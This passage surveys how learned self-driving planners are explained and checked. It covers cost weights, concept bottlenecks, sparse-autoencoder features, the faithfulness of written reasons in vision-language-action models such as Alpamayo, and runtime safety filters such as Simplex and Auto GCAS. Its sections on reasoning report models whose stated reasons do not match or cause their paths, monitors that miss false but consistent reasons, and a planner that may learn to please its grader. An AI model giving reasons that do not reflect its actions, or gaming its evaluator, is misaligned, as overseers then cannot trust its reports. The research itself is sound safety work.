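for every candidate path τ and picks the lowest total. Each f is an explainable cost, such as overlap with occupied space, and each w is a weight that the planner learns in training.

This example compares three paths past the double-parked van, using invented numbers. The first penalty is the probability that the path meets oncoming traffic, which the planner multiplies by a weight. The example gives the remaining penalties, for delay and discomfort, as a single weighted sum.

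| Path | Probability of meeting oncoming traffic | Delay and discomfort | Total, weight 100 | Total, weight 150 | Total, weight 250 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pull out now | 0.04 | 2 | 6 | 8 | 12 |
| Edge forward to see past the van | 0.01 | 6 | 7 | 7.5 | 8.5 |
| Wait behind the van | 0 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 |

With a weight of 100 the car pulls out, with 150 it edges forward, and with 250 it waits. The choice changes at a weight of about 133 and again at 200. A better probability estimate can also change the choice. If the weight stays at 100 but the probability for pulling out rises from 0.04 to 0.06, that path's score rises to 8 and the car edges forward.

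Correcting an estimate affects only this street at this moment, while changing a weight affects every encounter with oncoming traffic in every city, including those where hesitating is dangerous. The table also shows that, at a weight of 100, the planner accepts one more percentage point of risk to save one unit of delay and discomfort. A reviewer can object to that number, just as they can object to the eighty metres in the hand-written rule.

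### A correct description that the decision does not use

Suppose that a recording shows the school bus in the object list, correctly placed, with its stop arm out, and that the car stopped. Whether the detection had anything to do with the stop depends on how the list is connected to the planner. Write o for the readable description, z for the embeddings and a for the chosen path. There are three possible connections:

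- **Parallel outputs:** the network computes both o and a from z. Editing o cannot change a.
- **Mixed inputs:** the planner computes a from o and z together. Editing o might change a, or the planner might rely on z alone.
- **Bottleneck:** the planner computes a from o and has no access to z.

The Neural Motion Planner feeds shared features into two parallel branches. One detects vehicles and the other scores positions, with no connection from the detections to the scores. Sadat and colleagues, several of whom had worked on it, wrote a year later that such a planner "might ignore detections or motion forecasts". Because of this bypass problem, a correct object list shows that information about the bus was available in the shared features, but not that the planner used it.

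The same applies to Tesla's probes, the extra outputs that engineers attach to the network to study what it has detected, such as a three-dimensional reconstruction of the street. Elluswamy says that Tesla can use them in training and detach them when the car drives. Detaching them saves computing time, but if the action is the same without an output, that output did not help cause the action.

Waymo's published description suggests mixed inputs, since the decoder receives embeddings as well as objects. This hardly matters for checking paths separately, one of Waymo's purposes, because a check can reject any path that overlaps a listed object, however the planner arrived at it. It matters a great deal to an investigator who wants to know why the car did something, because the embeddings may have influenced the path in ways the object list doesn't show.

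In a test by Motional, a robotaxi developer, the car stopped for a cyclist every time, and the safety driver assumed that the planner had responded to the cyclist. In fact the planner had chosen a path that would have hit the cyclist, and a backup system had braked, according to MIT News' *System helps humans predict when self-driving cars will make mistakes*. Accounts differ on what went wrong. MIT News blames the planner's configuration for detecting cyclists. Tomov, who helped to lead the research at Motional, writes in *Inside the Brain of a Self-Driving Car* (2026) that the car detected the cyclist properly but the planner did not base its decisions on the detection. An engineer who checked only the detections would have missed such a bypass.

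### Forcing the decision through readable values

A strict bottleneck removes the bypass by denying the planner access to the embeddings. Sadat and colleagues give their planner the occupancy grid, the map, the route, the traffic lights and the car's own motion. For each moment of a candidate path, the penalty is the highest occupancy probability among the cells under the car. A further penalty multiplies the probability in a margin around the car by the car's speed, so passing close to something is penalised more at higher speeds. *QuAD* has embeddings of the whole scene, but its planner can use them only by querying the occupancy at particular places and times along each path.

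The bottleneck that exposed Motional's cyclist problem is CW-Net (Concept-Wrapper Network). Researchers from MIT and Motional inserted it into the middle of an existing planner. They trained it on 130 million labelled scenes to recognise concepts such as "close to cyclist" and "approaching stopped vehicle", and to reproduce the original planner's decisions. The last part of the planner has to use these concepts to choose a path, and a display shows the concepts to the driver as the car moves.

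In another test, the car kept stopping near a traffic cone, and the driver reasonably thought the cone was the cause. The researchers removed the cone, but the car stopped again. The display showed "approaching stopped vehicle", though there was no vehicle. Without the display, the driver's next theory might also have been wrong. In online studies with recordings from Las Vegas, people who received the explanations also predicted the car's behaviour better.

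Two sets of results suggest that a bottleneck does little harm to a planner's performance and may even improve it. Tomov reports a difference in driving capability of less than 1% when the team benchmarked CW-Net against leading planners. Sadat and colleagues found that their planner drove more like a human than earlier planners did in their tests, and collided much less.

But an average score is a poor measure of what a bottleneck removes. Anything the named values leave out can no longer affect the path. A grid of vehicles, bicycles and pedestrians cannot represent a goose that is standing rather than walking, and if one scene in 100,000 depends on such a detail, losing it has no visible effect on a benchmark score. Elluswamy's argument is about these rare scenes, and the bottleneck studies don't answer it. Motional's planner was also an early experimental version with, in Tomov's words,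 "notable gaps", so matching it is a modest standard. A fair test would compare the same large network with and without a bottleneck on situations that nobody considered when choosing the concepts.

Even a strict bottleneck can leak information that its labels don't describe. Concept values are usually decimals, and a network trained as a whole could learn to use the difference between 0.71 and 0.73 for "close to cyclist" to pass on something unrelated to cyclists. It could also learn to mark a puddle as faintly occupied, because the planner then steers around it as the human driver did. The driving would be good, but the grid would show an obstacle where there is none. Training the values against labelled scenes discourages this, and engineers can round the values to a few levels and check whether the driving changes.

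### Features inside the network

Developers who keep a single network can still inspect its activations, the numbers that each layer passes on for a given scene. A single activation can rarely be interpreted on its own. It may be high both at red lights and in left turns, probably because the network stores more patterns than it has activations and so spreads each pattern over many of them.

Mirzaie and Rosenhahn address this during training. They add a penalty that pushes a camera-based planner to use different parts of the image for different features, which makes it easier to show what a steering command depended on. In simulation their planner also committed fewer traffic infractions. A sparse autoencoder works on a network that is already trained. It is a small second network that rewrites the activations as a combination of a few recurring patterns, known as features. Gagvani and colleagues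 built one for a driving planner in four steps:

1. They recorded the 384 activations from which the planner generates its candidate paths.
2. An encoder turns these into 384 feature values, keeps the 24 largest and sets the rest to zero, along with any that are negative.
3. A decoder multiplies each remaining value by that feature's own pattern of activations and adds the results, which gives an approximate copy of the original 384 numbers.
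4. Training adjusts the encoder and the decoder until the copy is as close as possible.

If x is the rescaled activations, the features are z = ReLU(TopK(W₁x, 24)) and the copy is W₂z, where W₁ and W₂ are matrices learned in training. Each scene can use at most 24 features, so the autoencoder does best when each feature stands for something that occurs often. People then look at the scenes in which a feature is active and try to name it.

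The small planner in the October 2026 study receives the front camera image, four seconds of the car's own motion and an instruction to go left, right or straight on. Gagvani and colleagues trained it on 250,000 samples from a Waymo dataset of unusual situations. Its selected path deviates from the human driver's by an average of 1.40 metres over five seconds, compared with 1.48 to 1.50 metres for three comparable planners. This average is a weak indicator of safety, because a deviation of 1.40 metres could mean that the car is slightly slower than the human or that it has drifted towards the next lane.

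Many of the features formed groups. Four groups, found without labels, matched the route instruction in 98.3% of scenes. The instruction is one of the planner's inputs, so the activations were bound to contain it, and the match is weaker evidence than the figure suggests. A more informative test ran 9,000 images with every combination of three instructions and two motion histories. The image alone accounted for 14.3% of the variation in the features, and for another 18.5% in combination with the other inputs. The remaining 67% came from the instruction and the car's past motion. Past actions caused trouble in the imitation-learning tests, so this result is a reason for caution about what the features represent.

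To test whether features respond to the street itself, the researchers had an image model edit the camera pictures while the other inputs stayed the same. They started with 1,000 scenes and obtained 615 edited images, including 193 with lights changed from green to red, 145 with added pedestrians and 46 with added stop signs. In one scene, a red light sharply changed a handful of features and switched the path from driving on to a full stop. Other edits failed. One that inserted a stop sign also warped the street and removed the parked cars, while another added a perfectly clear stop sign that barely shortened the path.

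Finally, they steered the planner by raising one feature, decoding the result and running the rest of the planner from there. They tested each feature on the 64 scenes in which it was most active. The best feature for braking increased braking by 0.715 standard deviations, with an increase in every scene tested. The best feature for sideways movement shifted the end of the path by 0.431 standard deviations. These effects are real but moderate, well within the ordinary variation between scenes.

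The braking feature, number 137, also shows how easily a name can mislead. It belongs to a group that is most active when the car is going straight at high speed and braking less than average. Someone who named it from those scenes would probably call it "driving fast", yet raising it makes the planner brake. Across all the features active often enough to compare, a feature's usual association with braking had the same direction as the effect of raising it in only 56.7% of cases. For path curvature, the directions matched in 40.3% of cases, which is below chance.

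For safety, it matters most whether the features that respond to a red light, a stop sign or a pedestrian also make the car brake. They did in 61% of cases. The correlation between a feature's response to the edited image and its effect on braking was 0.172, so the response accounts for about 3% of the variation in that effect. Gagvani and colleagues call the relationship moderate and say that some features do not translate cleanly into braking.

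A small add-on that uses the features to correct the path scores reduced the average error by 3.44%, or about 5 centimetres. The same add-on reduced the error by 2.74% when it used the raw activations, so splitting them into features reduced the error by about one more centimetre.

### What a feature would need to support a safety claim

If engineers found a feature that seemed to mean "stop arm out" and wanted to use it in the safety case for school buses, they would first have to test it against the same kinds of requirement as any other stop-arm detector. The calculation for crash-free miles applies here too. To show with 95% confidence that the feature misses fewer than one bus in 1,000, they would need it to detect the stop arm on about 3,000 independent buses in a row. The driving study had 46 added stop signs. Even if a feature had responded correctly to all of them, its true miss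 rate could still have been 6%.

They would then have to show that the feature affects the decision. Folding the arm in the image should switch the feature off, and switching the feature off while the arm is out should make the planner less likely to stop. Both should hold in nearly every scene, and 61% agreement on direction is far below that. The tests also have to run in simulation or on a track, where the car's earlier actions affect what it encounters next. Gagvani and colleagues used only recordings, in which braking late does not bring the car any closer to the bus.

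The bypass problem also applies here. The decoder's copy of the activations is approximate, and the planner runs on the originals, so whatever the copy leaves out can still affect the path without appearing in any feature. Engineers could run the planner on the copy instead, which would make the autoencoder a bottleneck, but they would then have to measure how that affects the driving.

A feature can be useful long before it meets these conditions. If "stop arm out" is active in a recording and the car drives on, the scene is worth investigating, even if the feature is wrong a third of the time. A safety claim requires much more evidence, and engineers must collect it again for every release. Retraining changes the activations, so an autoencoder fitted to the old planner may no longer describe the new one, and feature 137 may mean something else or nothing.

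## Written reasoning and stated facts

Naming a feature inside a network takes a lot of work, and the name may still be wrong. Some planners describe their decisions in English instead. A vision-language-action model takes in images and text and produces actions, often with written reasoning. NVIDIA's Alpamayo, an openly available model that many researchers use for testing, writes a sentence before producing each path, such as "Nudge left due to the trash bin encroaching into our lane."

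Suppose a driving model writes that it is steering left because there is a bin in the lane. A reviewer needs to know whether the bin is there, whether the path goes left, and whether the car would have gone elsewhere if the sentence had been different. Each needs its own check, because the model might describe the bin correctly and still steer right. It might also steer left for some other reason, such as the car's earlier motion, and mention the bin because people usually would. The third question is about faithfulness, the degree to which a stated reason reflects what produced the decision, and it is by far the hardest to test.

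### How the model writes a reason and then a path

*Alpamayo-R1* (NVIDIA, 2025) sets out the design, which the later version 1.5 shares. The model works through a sequence in a fixed order: camera images, the car's own recent motion, the reason, the path. A language model writes the reason piece by piece from the images and the motion. A decoder then produces the path as 64 pairs of acceleration and curvature, one for every tenth of a second. The decoder is a transport model, so it starts from random numbers and moves them towards a plausible plan in ten small steps. If a(t) is the half-formed plan at time t of this process, each step computes

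a(t + 0.1) = a(t) + 0.1 · v(a(t), o, r)

where v is the velocity field, o stands for the images and past motion, and r is the reason. Because v depends on r, a different sentence can lead to a different path. But v also depends on o, so nothing forces the decoder to use the sentence at all. These are mixed inputs again, with English in place of an object list.

Alpamayo learned to write reasons from observers' best explanations of other people's driving, not from the drivers' own accounts. Annotators watched the two seconds before a driver's decision and noted what might have influenced it. They then watched the next six seconds to see what the driver did, and wrote a sentence linking the decision to causes they had already noted. This order kept them from citing events that happened after the decision. People verified roughly a tenth of the data, and models such as GPT-5 labelled the rest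 in a similar way.

The last stage of training rewards good paths, reasons that a larger model rates highly, and agreement between the paths and the reasons. NVIDIA reports that this stage raised agreement by 37%. The company also suggests that written reasoning could support safety checks while the car is driving.

### Whether the reason is true

Yu, Feng and Elbaum (2026) tested that suggestion in *Drive the Thoughts*. They ran Alpamayo 1.5 in street scenes that NVIDIA had reconstructed from real drives, and collected 150 pairs, each containing a reason and a path. Annotators judged each reason without looking at the path. They called a reason reliable if the images supported its description of the scene, the proposed manoeuvre was safe, and the manoeuvre followed from the stated facts.

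Only 100 of the 150 reasons passed. Of the 50 that failed, 43 cited something the images did not support, such as a vehicle directly ahead that was really in the next lane. Seven proposed something dangerous, in one case pulling out to overtake towards an oncoming car, and six did not make sense as arguments. Some failed in more than one way. Reasons for changing lanes were reliable in only 16 of 42 cases and reasons for yielding in 3 of 8, compared with 61 of 75 for keeping to the lane and 40 of 52 for following another vehicle. The model does worst where it has to work out the lane layout or judge a gap, and a reviewer would probably most want those decisions explained.

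Yu and colleagues chose the pairs for variety, so a third is not an estimate of the error rate in ordinary traffic. One annotator labelled most of the pairs, though a second agreed on nine of the ten that both labelled. NVIDIA has released a successor, Alpamayo 2 Super, since Yu and colleagues collected the data.

A sentence can also be true and name the wrong cause. Suppose a car crosses a junction with a green light overhead, a pedestrian waiting by the crossing and a van parked on the right. A model could accurately mention all three, but only the light explains why the car is moving. *CausalDriveBench* (Chembu, Rao and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models, ten of them built for driving, on 7,285 questions about such distinctions. Five in six questions needed only a yes or no, yet the best model got 70.6% right and four scored below chance. Models that answered better were no better at adjusting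 their paths when the researchers described a change to the scene. With only 13 models, the study could have missed a modest link, but a fluent account of a junction is poor evidence about how a model drives.

### Whether the path matches the reason

Yu and colleagues then compared the 100 reliable reasons with their paths. In 26 cases the path did not match the reason, for example by staying in its lane after a sentence about changing lanes. Seven of those 26 paths (27%) were unsafe, compared with two of the 74 matching paths (3%). If mismatches were unrelated to danger, a split at least this uneven would occur about once in 1,000 samples, so the link is probably real even though it is based on nine unsafe paths.

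Software that detects mismatches has to relate a phrase such as "nudge left" to a list of positions, which is difficult, as the path past the trash bin shows. The car moved left within its lane, from 0.96 metres right of centre to 0.54 metres left of it. But the road curved right, so after 6.4 seconds the path ended 6.58 metres to the right of the car's original heading, which looks like the opposite of the stated manoeuvre.

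Yu and colleagues built three monitors. The first looks up phrases in a dictionary and compares them with labels for the car's motion. The second gives the sentence and the raw positions to an AI model, which judges whether they agree. The third, which is lane-aware, also gives the model the car's position relative to the lane. The table shows the range across four such models. F1 combines the share of mismatches that a monitor catches with the share of its alarms that are correct, and a perfect monitor scores 1.

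| Monitor | Mismatches caught (of 26) | F1 for mismatches | Unsafe paths flagged (of 9) | Safe paths flagged (of 91) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phrase dictionary | 9 | 0.38 | 2 | 20 |
| AI judge, raw positions | 18–22 | 0.56–0.62 | 5–6 | 28–44 |
| AI judge, lane positions | 21–23 | 0.65–0.82 | 7 | 18–38 |

The best version detects mismatches well but is poor at detecting danger, since 18 of the 25 paths it flagged were safe. A better judge would hardly help, because a perfect one would have flagged all 26 mismatches, and 19 of those paths were safe. Two simple safety monitors that do not use the reason did worse, flagging at most four of the nine unsafe paths, but Yu and colleagues present them as reference points rather than strong competitors.

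A car cannot brake at every alarm if one safe plan in five triggers a false one. With one of the smaller judges, waiting for two alarms in a row raised the share of correct alarms from 58% to 88%, but lowered the share of mismatches caught from 88% to 60%. Speed is another obstacle, since the planner makes a new plan every tenth of a second. One large language model took 3.75 seconds to judge a typical pair, during which a car at 50 km/h travels 52 metres. A model that returns only probabilities took about 0.1 seconds, but it had the lowest F1 of the four.

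The monitor also depends on the stated reason being true, and in this study people screened the reasons. If Alpamayo generated a false reason, such as that a school bus had no signals on, and then drove past the bus, the reason and the path would agree and the monitor would not raise an alarm. Eight of the 50 pairs with unreliable reasons had unsafe paths, so this gap matters at least as much as the false alarms.

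### Whether the reason caused the path

Agreement between a model's stated reason and its planned path is weak evidence that the reason caused the path, because the model may derive both from the same images. In *More Than Meets the Eye?*, Song, Huai and colleagues (2025) altered the record of the car's past motion in a scene where the car was waiting. Their model still wrote that the car should stay stopped for the red light and the pedestrians, but it planned a path in which the car set off. The path followed the altered history, much as the networks in the imitation-learning tests followed their own earlier actions.

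A more direct test is to change the sentence and see whether the path changes. Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, did this with four models. They let the model write its reason, edited the text, and had the model generate a path from the edited text with the same images and random seed. Any change of wording might disturb the path a little, so they also tried a paraphrase with the same meaning and subtracted its effect:

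effect = (distance between edited and original path) − (distance between paraphrased and original path)

For scale, they measured how far the path moves when the camera images are blank. The table gives average distances in metres over the whole path. The ORION figures come from a different set of recordings than the others.

| Edit | AutoVLA | ORION | Alpamayo-R1 | Alpamayo 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
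| Delete the reason | 0.67 | 0.18 | 0.22 | 0.01 |
| Replace it with meaningless filler | 0.44 | 0.19 | 0.03 | 0.10 |
| Rewrite the decision as a different one | 0.26 | −0.02 | 0.48 | 0.64 |
| Negate the decision | 0.04 | 0.11 | 0.10 | 0.60 |
| Insert another scene's decision | 0.11 | 0.02 | 0.07 | 0.48 |
| Blank the cameras | 2.58 | 2.41 | 3.24 | 3.28 |

AutoVLA and ORION respond more to the presence of text than to its meaning. Telling ORION to do something different had no more effect than a paraphrase. Of the four systems, only Alpamayo 1.5 responds substantially to all three changes of meaning, and even those effects are only 14% to 19% as large as that of blanking the cameras. Manalu and colleagues conclude that reasoning and driving are weakly coupled.

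For Alpamayo 1.5, that conclusion depends heavily on using blanked cameras as the comparison. Blanking the cameras is about the most drastic change possible to a driving model's input. Changing "nudge left" to "nudge right" should move the path by a metre or two at most, so even a faithful model would score well below 100%. The edited sentence also contradicts the images, which the model should give some weight.

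Manalu and colleagues also left the reasons unedited and checked whether each path ended on the side its reason named. AutoVLA's did in 187 of 202 scenes and Alpamayo 1.5's in 71 of 155, slightly below chance. However, they judged the side by the path's end point and describe no correction for bends in the road. By that measure, the trash-bin path went the wrong way. AutoVLA's left and right paths ended about seven metres apart, so many were probably turns, where bends in the road matter less. In Yu and colleagues' sample, where people took the lane into account, 74% of Alpamayo 1.5's paths matched their reliable reasons. The two samples differ, but road geometry probably explains some of the apparent contradiction.

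In the other experiment, Manalu and colleagues removed an object that the model had cited, such as a stopped truck, from every camera view and ran the model again. They did this with three of the models, on between 104 and 164 objects each. The new reasons consistently left out the removed object, but the paths did not always change to match. In one scene, Alpamayo 1.5 changed its stated reason from nudging right around a truck to nudging left because of another vehicle, but drove almost the same path as before. Manalu and colleagues do not count how often this happened.

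### Why another test found a strong effect

*VLADriveBench* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, 2026) seems to reach the opposite conclusion. The researchers, working at Uber, replaced the reasoning of Alpamayo 1.5 while it drove in CARLA, a driving simulator. On an empty road, inserting a sentence about stopping for a stationary car shortened each plan by 0.39 metres over its first two seconds. A sentence about accelerating lengthened the plan by 0.08 metres. When the researchers kept inserting the false sentence about stopping and let the car follow the resulting plans, it had travelled 20.1 metres less after 5.9 seconds. As a control, they inserted the model's own sentence in the same way, and individual plans did not change. These results show that the content of the written reasoning influences this model's plans in the direction of its meaning.

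ORION also failed this test. Sentences about a pedestrian in the lane made it drive faster. One of its own texts slowed it down, but the same words in random order slowed it just as much, and the single word "depicts", repeated, slowed it more. Yet ORION's stated intentions matched its actions better than Alpamayo's did, so someone who checked only for agreement would have wrongly picked ORION as the faithful model.

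The two studies mostly agree about which models respond to meaning. In both, Alpamayo 1.5 responds to it more than its predecessor does, and ORION does not respond to it. They disagree about how much this matters, mostly because their set-ups differ. Nguyen and colleagues used CARLA, whose images look unlike the real roads on which NVIDIA trained Alpamayo. This probably weakens the influence of vision and strengthens that of the text, so they call their effects upper bounds. Their road was also empty, so the images gave no competing reason to slow down or swerve. Manalu and colleagues used real recordings in Alpamayo's own format, where the camera images have much more influence. They also measured single plans, whereas the 20 metres in Nguyen and colleagues' study built up over several seconds of repeated false sentences. For single plans, both studies found effects of roughly half a metre.

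So the sentence is one cause of Alpamayo 1.5's path, and how much it affects the path depends on what other information the model has. Nguyen and colleagues found the same when they gave the model false reassurance about a real obstacle. It still stopped for a car that filled the lane, but the text could outweigh a hazard that was less conspicuous in the images. Faithful reasoning therefore has a serious drawback, because false sentences also affect how the car drives, and a third of the sentences in Yu and colleagues' sample were unreliable. If a model's sentences have no effect on its driving, their errors don't either, but then nobody can use them to explain what the model did.

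### Training a model to mean what it writes

In *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026) distinguish reasoning that improves the driving from reasoning that reflects how the model chose its path. Training can improve one without the other. They compared 200 outputs from Alpamayo before and after its reward-based training, and often found that the paths had improved while the reasons had stayed the same or got worse.

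Their remedy is a second model, Pinocchio, which checks each link in a chain: whether the description fits the images, whether the justification follows from the description, whether the chosen manoeuvre follows from the justification, and whether the path carries out both the manoeuvre and the justification. They trained their own planner with Pinocchio's verdicts as part of the reward. On about 20,000 scenes from Germany, every link held in 61.4% of its outputs, compared with 43.4% for a planner rewarded only for accurate paths and 57.5% for one whose reasons a general-purpose model had compared with reference reasons. Its path error was 4.32 metres, about 4% more than the 4.17 metres of the planner trained on paths alone.

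That is a small drawback if the consistency is real. But Pinocchio was trained on labels from Google's Gemini, which also graded the final results, so the planner may partly have learned to produce outputs that Gemini rates highly. Gemini did agree with the majority of human annotators in 87% to 95% of cases, depending on the link. Foutter and colleagues also hoped that faithful reasoning would help with rare dangers, and tested this by inserting fires, falling cyclists and oncoming vehicles into 66 scenes. Their planner's reason and path were both appropriate in five scenes (7.6%), compared with three (4.6%) for Alpamayo 1.5.

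Foutter and colleagues show that even perfect scores would not establish that a model's stated reasons cause its choice of path. If the model does choose its path through those reasons, every link in the chain must hold. But every link could also hold if the model computed the path directly from the images and wrote a flawless justification alongside it. Training on consistency makes the reasons describe the path more accurately, which is useful for a monitor, but the only way to find out whether they cause the path is to change them and see whether the path changes.

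### Taking the facts out of the planner

Jain and colleagues avoided this problem by leaving an existing planner, Drive-JEPA, unchanged and having another model state facts about the scene. Ordinary code then applied those facts to the planner's paths, so it was clear how a fact could affect the driving.

The second model fills in a fact sheet with the free width on each side, which neighbouring lanes carry oncoming traffic, the colour of the traffic light and the distance to its stop line, the gap to the vehicle ahead, the positions and speeds of other road users, and the free distance, which is how far the car can go before it has to stop. The model produced a readable sheet for only 7% of real scenes before special training and for all of them afterwards. In real scenes that required a stop, the free distance was within 2 metres of the truth 72% of the time, but 20% of the time the sheet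 showed the way as clear. The model also missed about a third of the red lights.

Drive-JEPA proposes 32 paths and picks the one with its highest score. The fact check removes any path that breaks one of five clauses:

- No corner of the car goes more than half a metre outside the stated free width.
- The car stays at least half a metre from every stated road user, assuming each keeps its stated velocity.
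- The car does not drive in an oncoming lane.
- The car stops before the line at a red light.
- The front of the car goes no more than 3 metres beyond the stated free distance.

The planner then selects the highest-ranked remaining path. If no paths remain, it follows its original choice, so the check is weaker than a hard constraint.

For comparison, Jain and colleagues gave the same facts to two learned components, one that re-ranked the 32 paths and a retrained version of the planner's final layers. They tested everything on a benchmark of difficult scenes. The benchmark's score, out of 100, combines progress and comfort with tests for collisions, leaving the road, wrong-way driving and running red lights. The table gives each gain with its 95% interval. The matched control is again the planner's next-best path in the same frames.

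| Use of the facts | Score | Gain over no facts | Gain over another scene's facts | Gain over matched control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original planner) | 41.2 | – | – | – |
| Fact check, stated facts | 43.6 | 2.4 (0.1 to 4.7) | 3.5 (1.0 to 5.9) | 2.0 (−0.1 to 4.2) |
| Fact check, exact facts | 45.6 | 4.4 (2.4 to 6.4) | 4.4 (2.4 to 6.5) | 3.6 (1.7 to 5.6) |
| Learned re-ranker | 35.5 | −1.1 (−2.9 to 0.6) | – | – |
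| Retrained final layers | 39.4 | −1.4 (−3.4 to 0.6) | – | – |

The facts did not detectably improve either learned component. The re-ranker did use them, since it changed its choice in more than a third of frames when the researchers removed them, but only about half of the paths it chose were consistent with the fact sheet. Both components scored below the unmodified planner even without the facts, so a better design might benefit more from the same information.

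The fact check raised the score by 2.4 points. Its margin over the matched control was 2.0 points, with an interval that just includes zero, so the result is compatible with a benefit of four points or with none. Exact facts, taken from the map and from annotations, gave a margin of 3.6 points, which is clearly above zero. This is the best evidence in the experiment that true facts can improve driving through such a rule. However, no car on the road has exact facts, and the difference between exact and stated facts was too uncertain to distinguish from zero.

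When the check used the stated facts, it changed the path in 1,221 frames, about a fifth of the total. Jain and colleagues then ran the removed paths in the simulator, and 40% failed the matching test, for example by running the red light that the fact sheet reported. In the other 60%, either the fact was wrong or the path would not have caused that failure.

Jain and colleagues retrained the fact model on its most common errors, which involved red lights near a stop line and slow vehicles 20 to 40 metres ahead. Those facts became more accurate, but the gain from the check fell from 2.4 points to 1.2. The intervals are wide, so the drop may well be due to chance. Even so, more accurate facts cannot be taken as evidence of better driving.

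They also built a stronger system around the same planner, adding a learned path scorer and a component that keeps successive plans consistent. Neither addition uses the stated facts, and together they raised the score from 41.2 to 51.8. Limiting the car to the stated free distance then raised the score by 0.3 points on the difficult scenes but lowered it by 2.0 on a separate set of ordinary scenes. On the ordinary set, the limit helped in the 3% of scenes where the original planner failed, but slowed the car unnecessarily in many others. In some of the failures, the limit helped even though the stated distance was wrong, which suggests that the benefit came from stopping earlier.

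### What an audit trail of stated facts proves

A log from the fact check would show which path the planner preferred, which clause removed it and which stated fact the clause relied on. A reviewer can confirm that the fact caused the change by deleting it, running the code again and seeing the preferred path return. A log of Alpamayo's sentences shows only what the model wrote, and somebody would have to edit the sentences and rerun the model to learn more. The fact-check log is an advantage in a safety case because a reviewer can compare each fact with the map or the recording and collect the errors by type.

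The trail doesn't prove that the fact was true or that the change made the car safer. Only 40% of the changes in the experiment prevented the failure that would be named in the log, and the comparison with the matched control doesn't establish whether the facts improved the driving at all. Jain and colleagues say that the trail supports evidence about the facts but cannot replace it.

The log of changes also does not record omissions. When the model misses a red light, no clause removes a path, so the log has no entry. An operator can partly fix this by storing the whole fact sheet for every frame, so that an investigator can see that the light is missing from it. But a fact sheet has entries only for what its designers thought of, and this one has none for a school bus's stop arm. The developer could easily add one, but would then have to test it on as many buses as any other stop-arm detector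 would need.

The Austin incident left a trail of this kind. Investigators could reconstruct each step, and the stated fact, the remote assistant's "No", was false.

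## Checking and replacing the proposed action

Jain and colleagues' fact check could not supply an action when it rejected every path. A safety filter is software that checks a proposed action and blocks or corrects it if it breaks a hard constraint, so it needs a safe replacement. Engineers usually provide a fallback controller, which is simpler and better understood than the learned planner and takes over when the filter rejects the planner's output.

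### Switching while recovery is still possible

The standard arrangement is the Simplex architecture. A high-performance controller proposes an action, a decision module tests it, and a simple, thoroughly verified controller takes over if the action fails the test. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (Nesti, Salamini and colleagues, 2025) traces the idea to engineers who wanted to try new controllers on safety-critical machines. The Boeing 777 has a similar design. According to Jackson and colleagues, it runs a complex, highly optimised controller alongside a second controller, based on the control laws of the older 747, that keeps the aircraft within the older design's limits.

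A fallback that can bring a car safely to a stop doesn't need to plan its route. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) describes this as separating capability from authority. The learned controller is more capable than the fallback, but its commands reach the brakes and steering only while the checks allow it.

When a filter checks a planner's proposed actions and replaces unsafe ones, engineers have to verify only the filter's decision module and fallback. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, point out that engineers don't have to repeat this work when the planner changes. Retraining a planner weakens the evidence from its test mileage, but a proof about the filter still holds. Engineers do have to protect the filter from the planner's faults. Nesti and colleagues run the neural network under ordinary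 Linux and keep the monitor and fallback in an isolated partition of the same chip, so that the fallback can still act if the network misses a deadline or an attacker takes over Linux.

Deciding when to switch is harder. A moving car needs room to stop, so the filter has to act before the car reaches the last recoverable state, meaning the last state from which the fallback can still avoid breaking the constraint.

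Suppose a car is approaching a stationary school bus at 13.9 m/s (50 km/h) and can brake at 6 m/s². Ignoring brake delay, it needs 16.1 metres to stop. The planner issues a command every tenth of a second and can command an acceleration of at most 2 m/s². If the car brakes 17 metres from the bus, it stops with 0.9 metres to spare. If the filter instead allows one more command, and that command is for maximum acceleration, the car is then 15.6 metres from the bus, travelling at 14.1 m/s, and needs 16.6 metres to stop. Even if the fallback then brakes as hard as possible, the car hits the bus at 3.4 m/s.

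So the filter has to test whether the fallback could recover after the planner's next command. For a distance D, a cycle time T, an acceleration A and a braking rate B, it can pass the command to accelerate only if

D > vT + AT²/2 + (v + AT)²/(2B)

In this example, the filter has to switch at 18 metres.

For a car and a stationary obstacle, this takes one line of algebra, but most machines are more complicated. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) concludes that the switching rule is only as good as the description of the states from which the fallback can recover. The filter switches too late if the description includes too many states, and interrupts harmless driving if it includes too few. Engineers can calculate these states in advance, as Nesti and colleagues did for a balancing pendulum, or the filter can simulate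 the fallback's manoeuvre from the current state in every cycle. Hobbs and colleagues note that simulation works better for complex machines and changing surroundings, but becomes less accurate the further ahead it goes.

The system also needs a rule for returning control to the planner. If the planner regains control as soon as the car is safe, it and the fallback controller can alternate rapidly, so some designs keep the fallback active until the car meets a separate release condition.

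### Ground-collision avoidance in fighter aircraft

F-16 fighters have flown with a filter of this kind, the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), since 2014. In May 2016, a student pilot over Arizona lost consciousness in a turn at nearly 9 g, and his aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds. At about the moment his instructor radioed him to recover, Auto GCAS rolled the wings level and pulled up, and the aircraft recovered less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

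The system compares the path of this one recovery manoeuvre with a digital map of the terrain, and starts the manoeuvre when the path would enter a safety buffer above the ground. Hobbs and colleagues report that its developers ranked their requirements in the order "do no harm, do not interfere, and prevent collisions". This order makes sense because pilots can turn the system off, and one said that a single false pull-up would probably make them do so. In a 1995 study, pilots flew towards the ground and pulled up at the limit of their comfort. The developers concluded from the results that the system would not be a nuisance if it acted with less than 1.5 seconds left, because an alert pilot would already have pulled up.

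Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* credits the system with saving 13 pilots and 12 F-16s, while the Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* counts 12 pilots and 11 aircraft. Both counts are probably several years old, since Lockheed Martin describes an installation due in June 2019 as still planned. The laboratory also says the system can prevent 98% of crashes in which a pilot flies a working aircraft into the ground. Weber (2024), in *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS*, attributes 75% of F-16 pilot deaths to such crashes. The saves have no control group, but an unconscious pilot in a dive would be very unlikely to recover in time without help.

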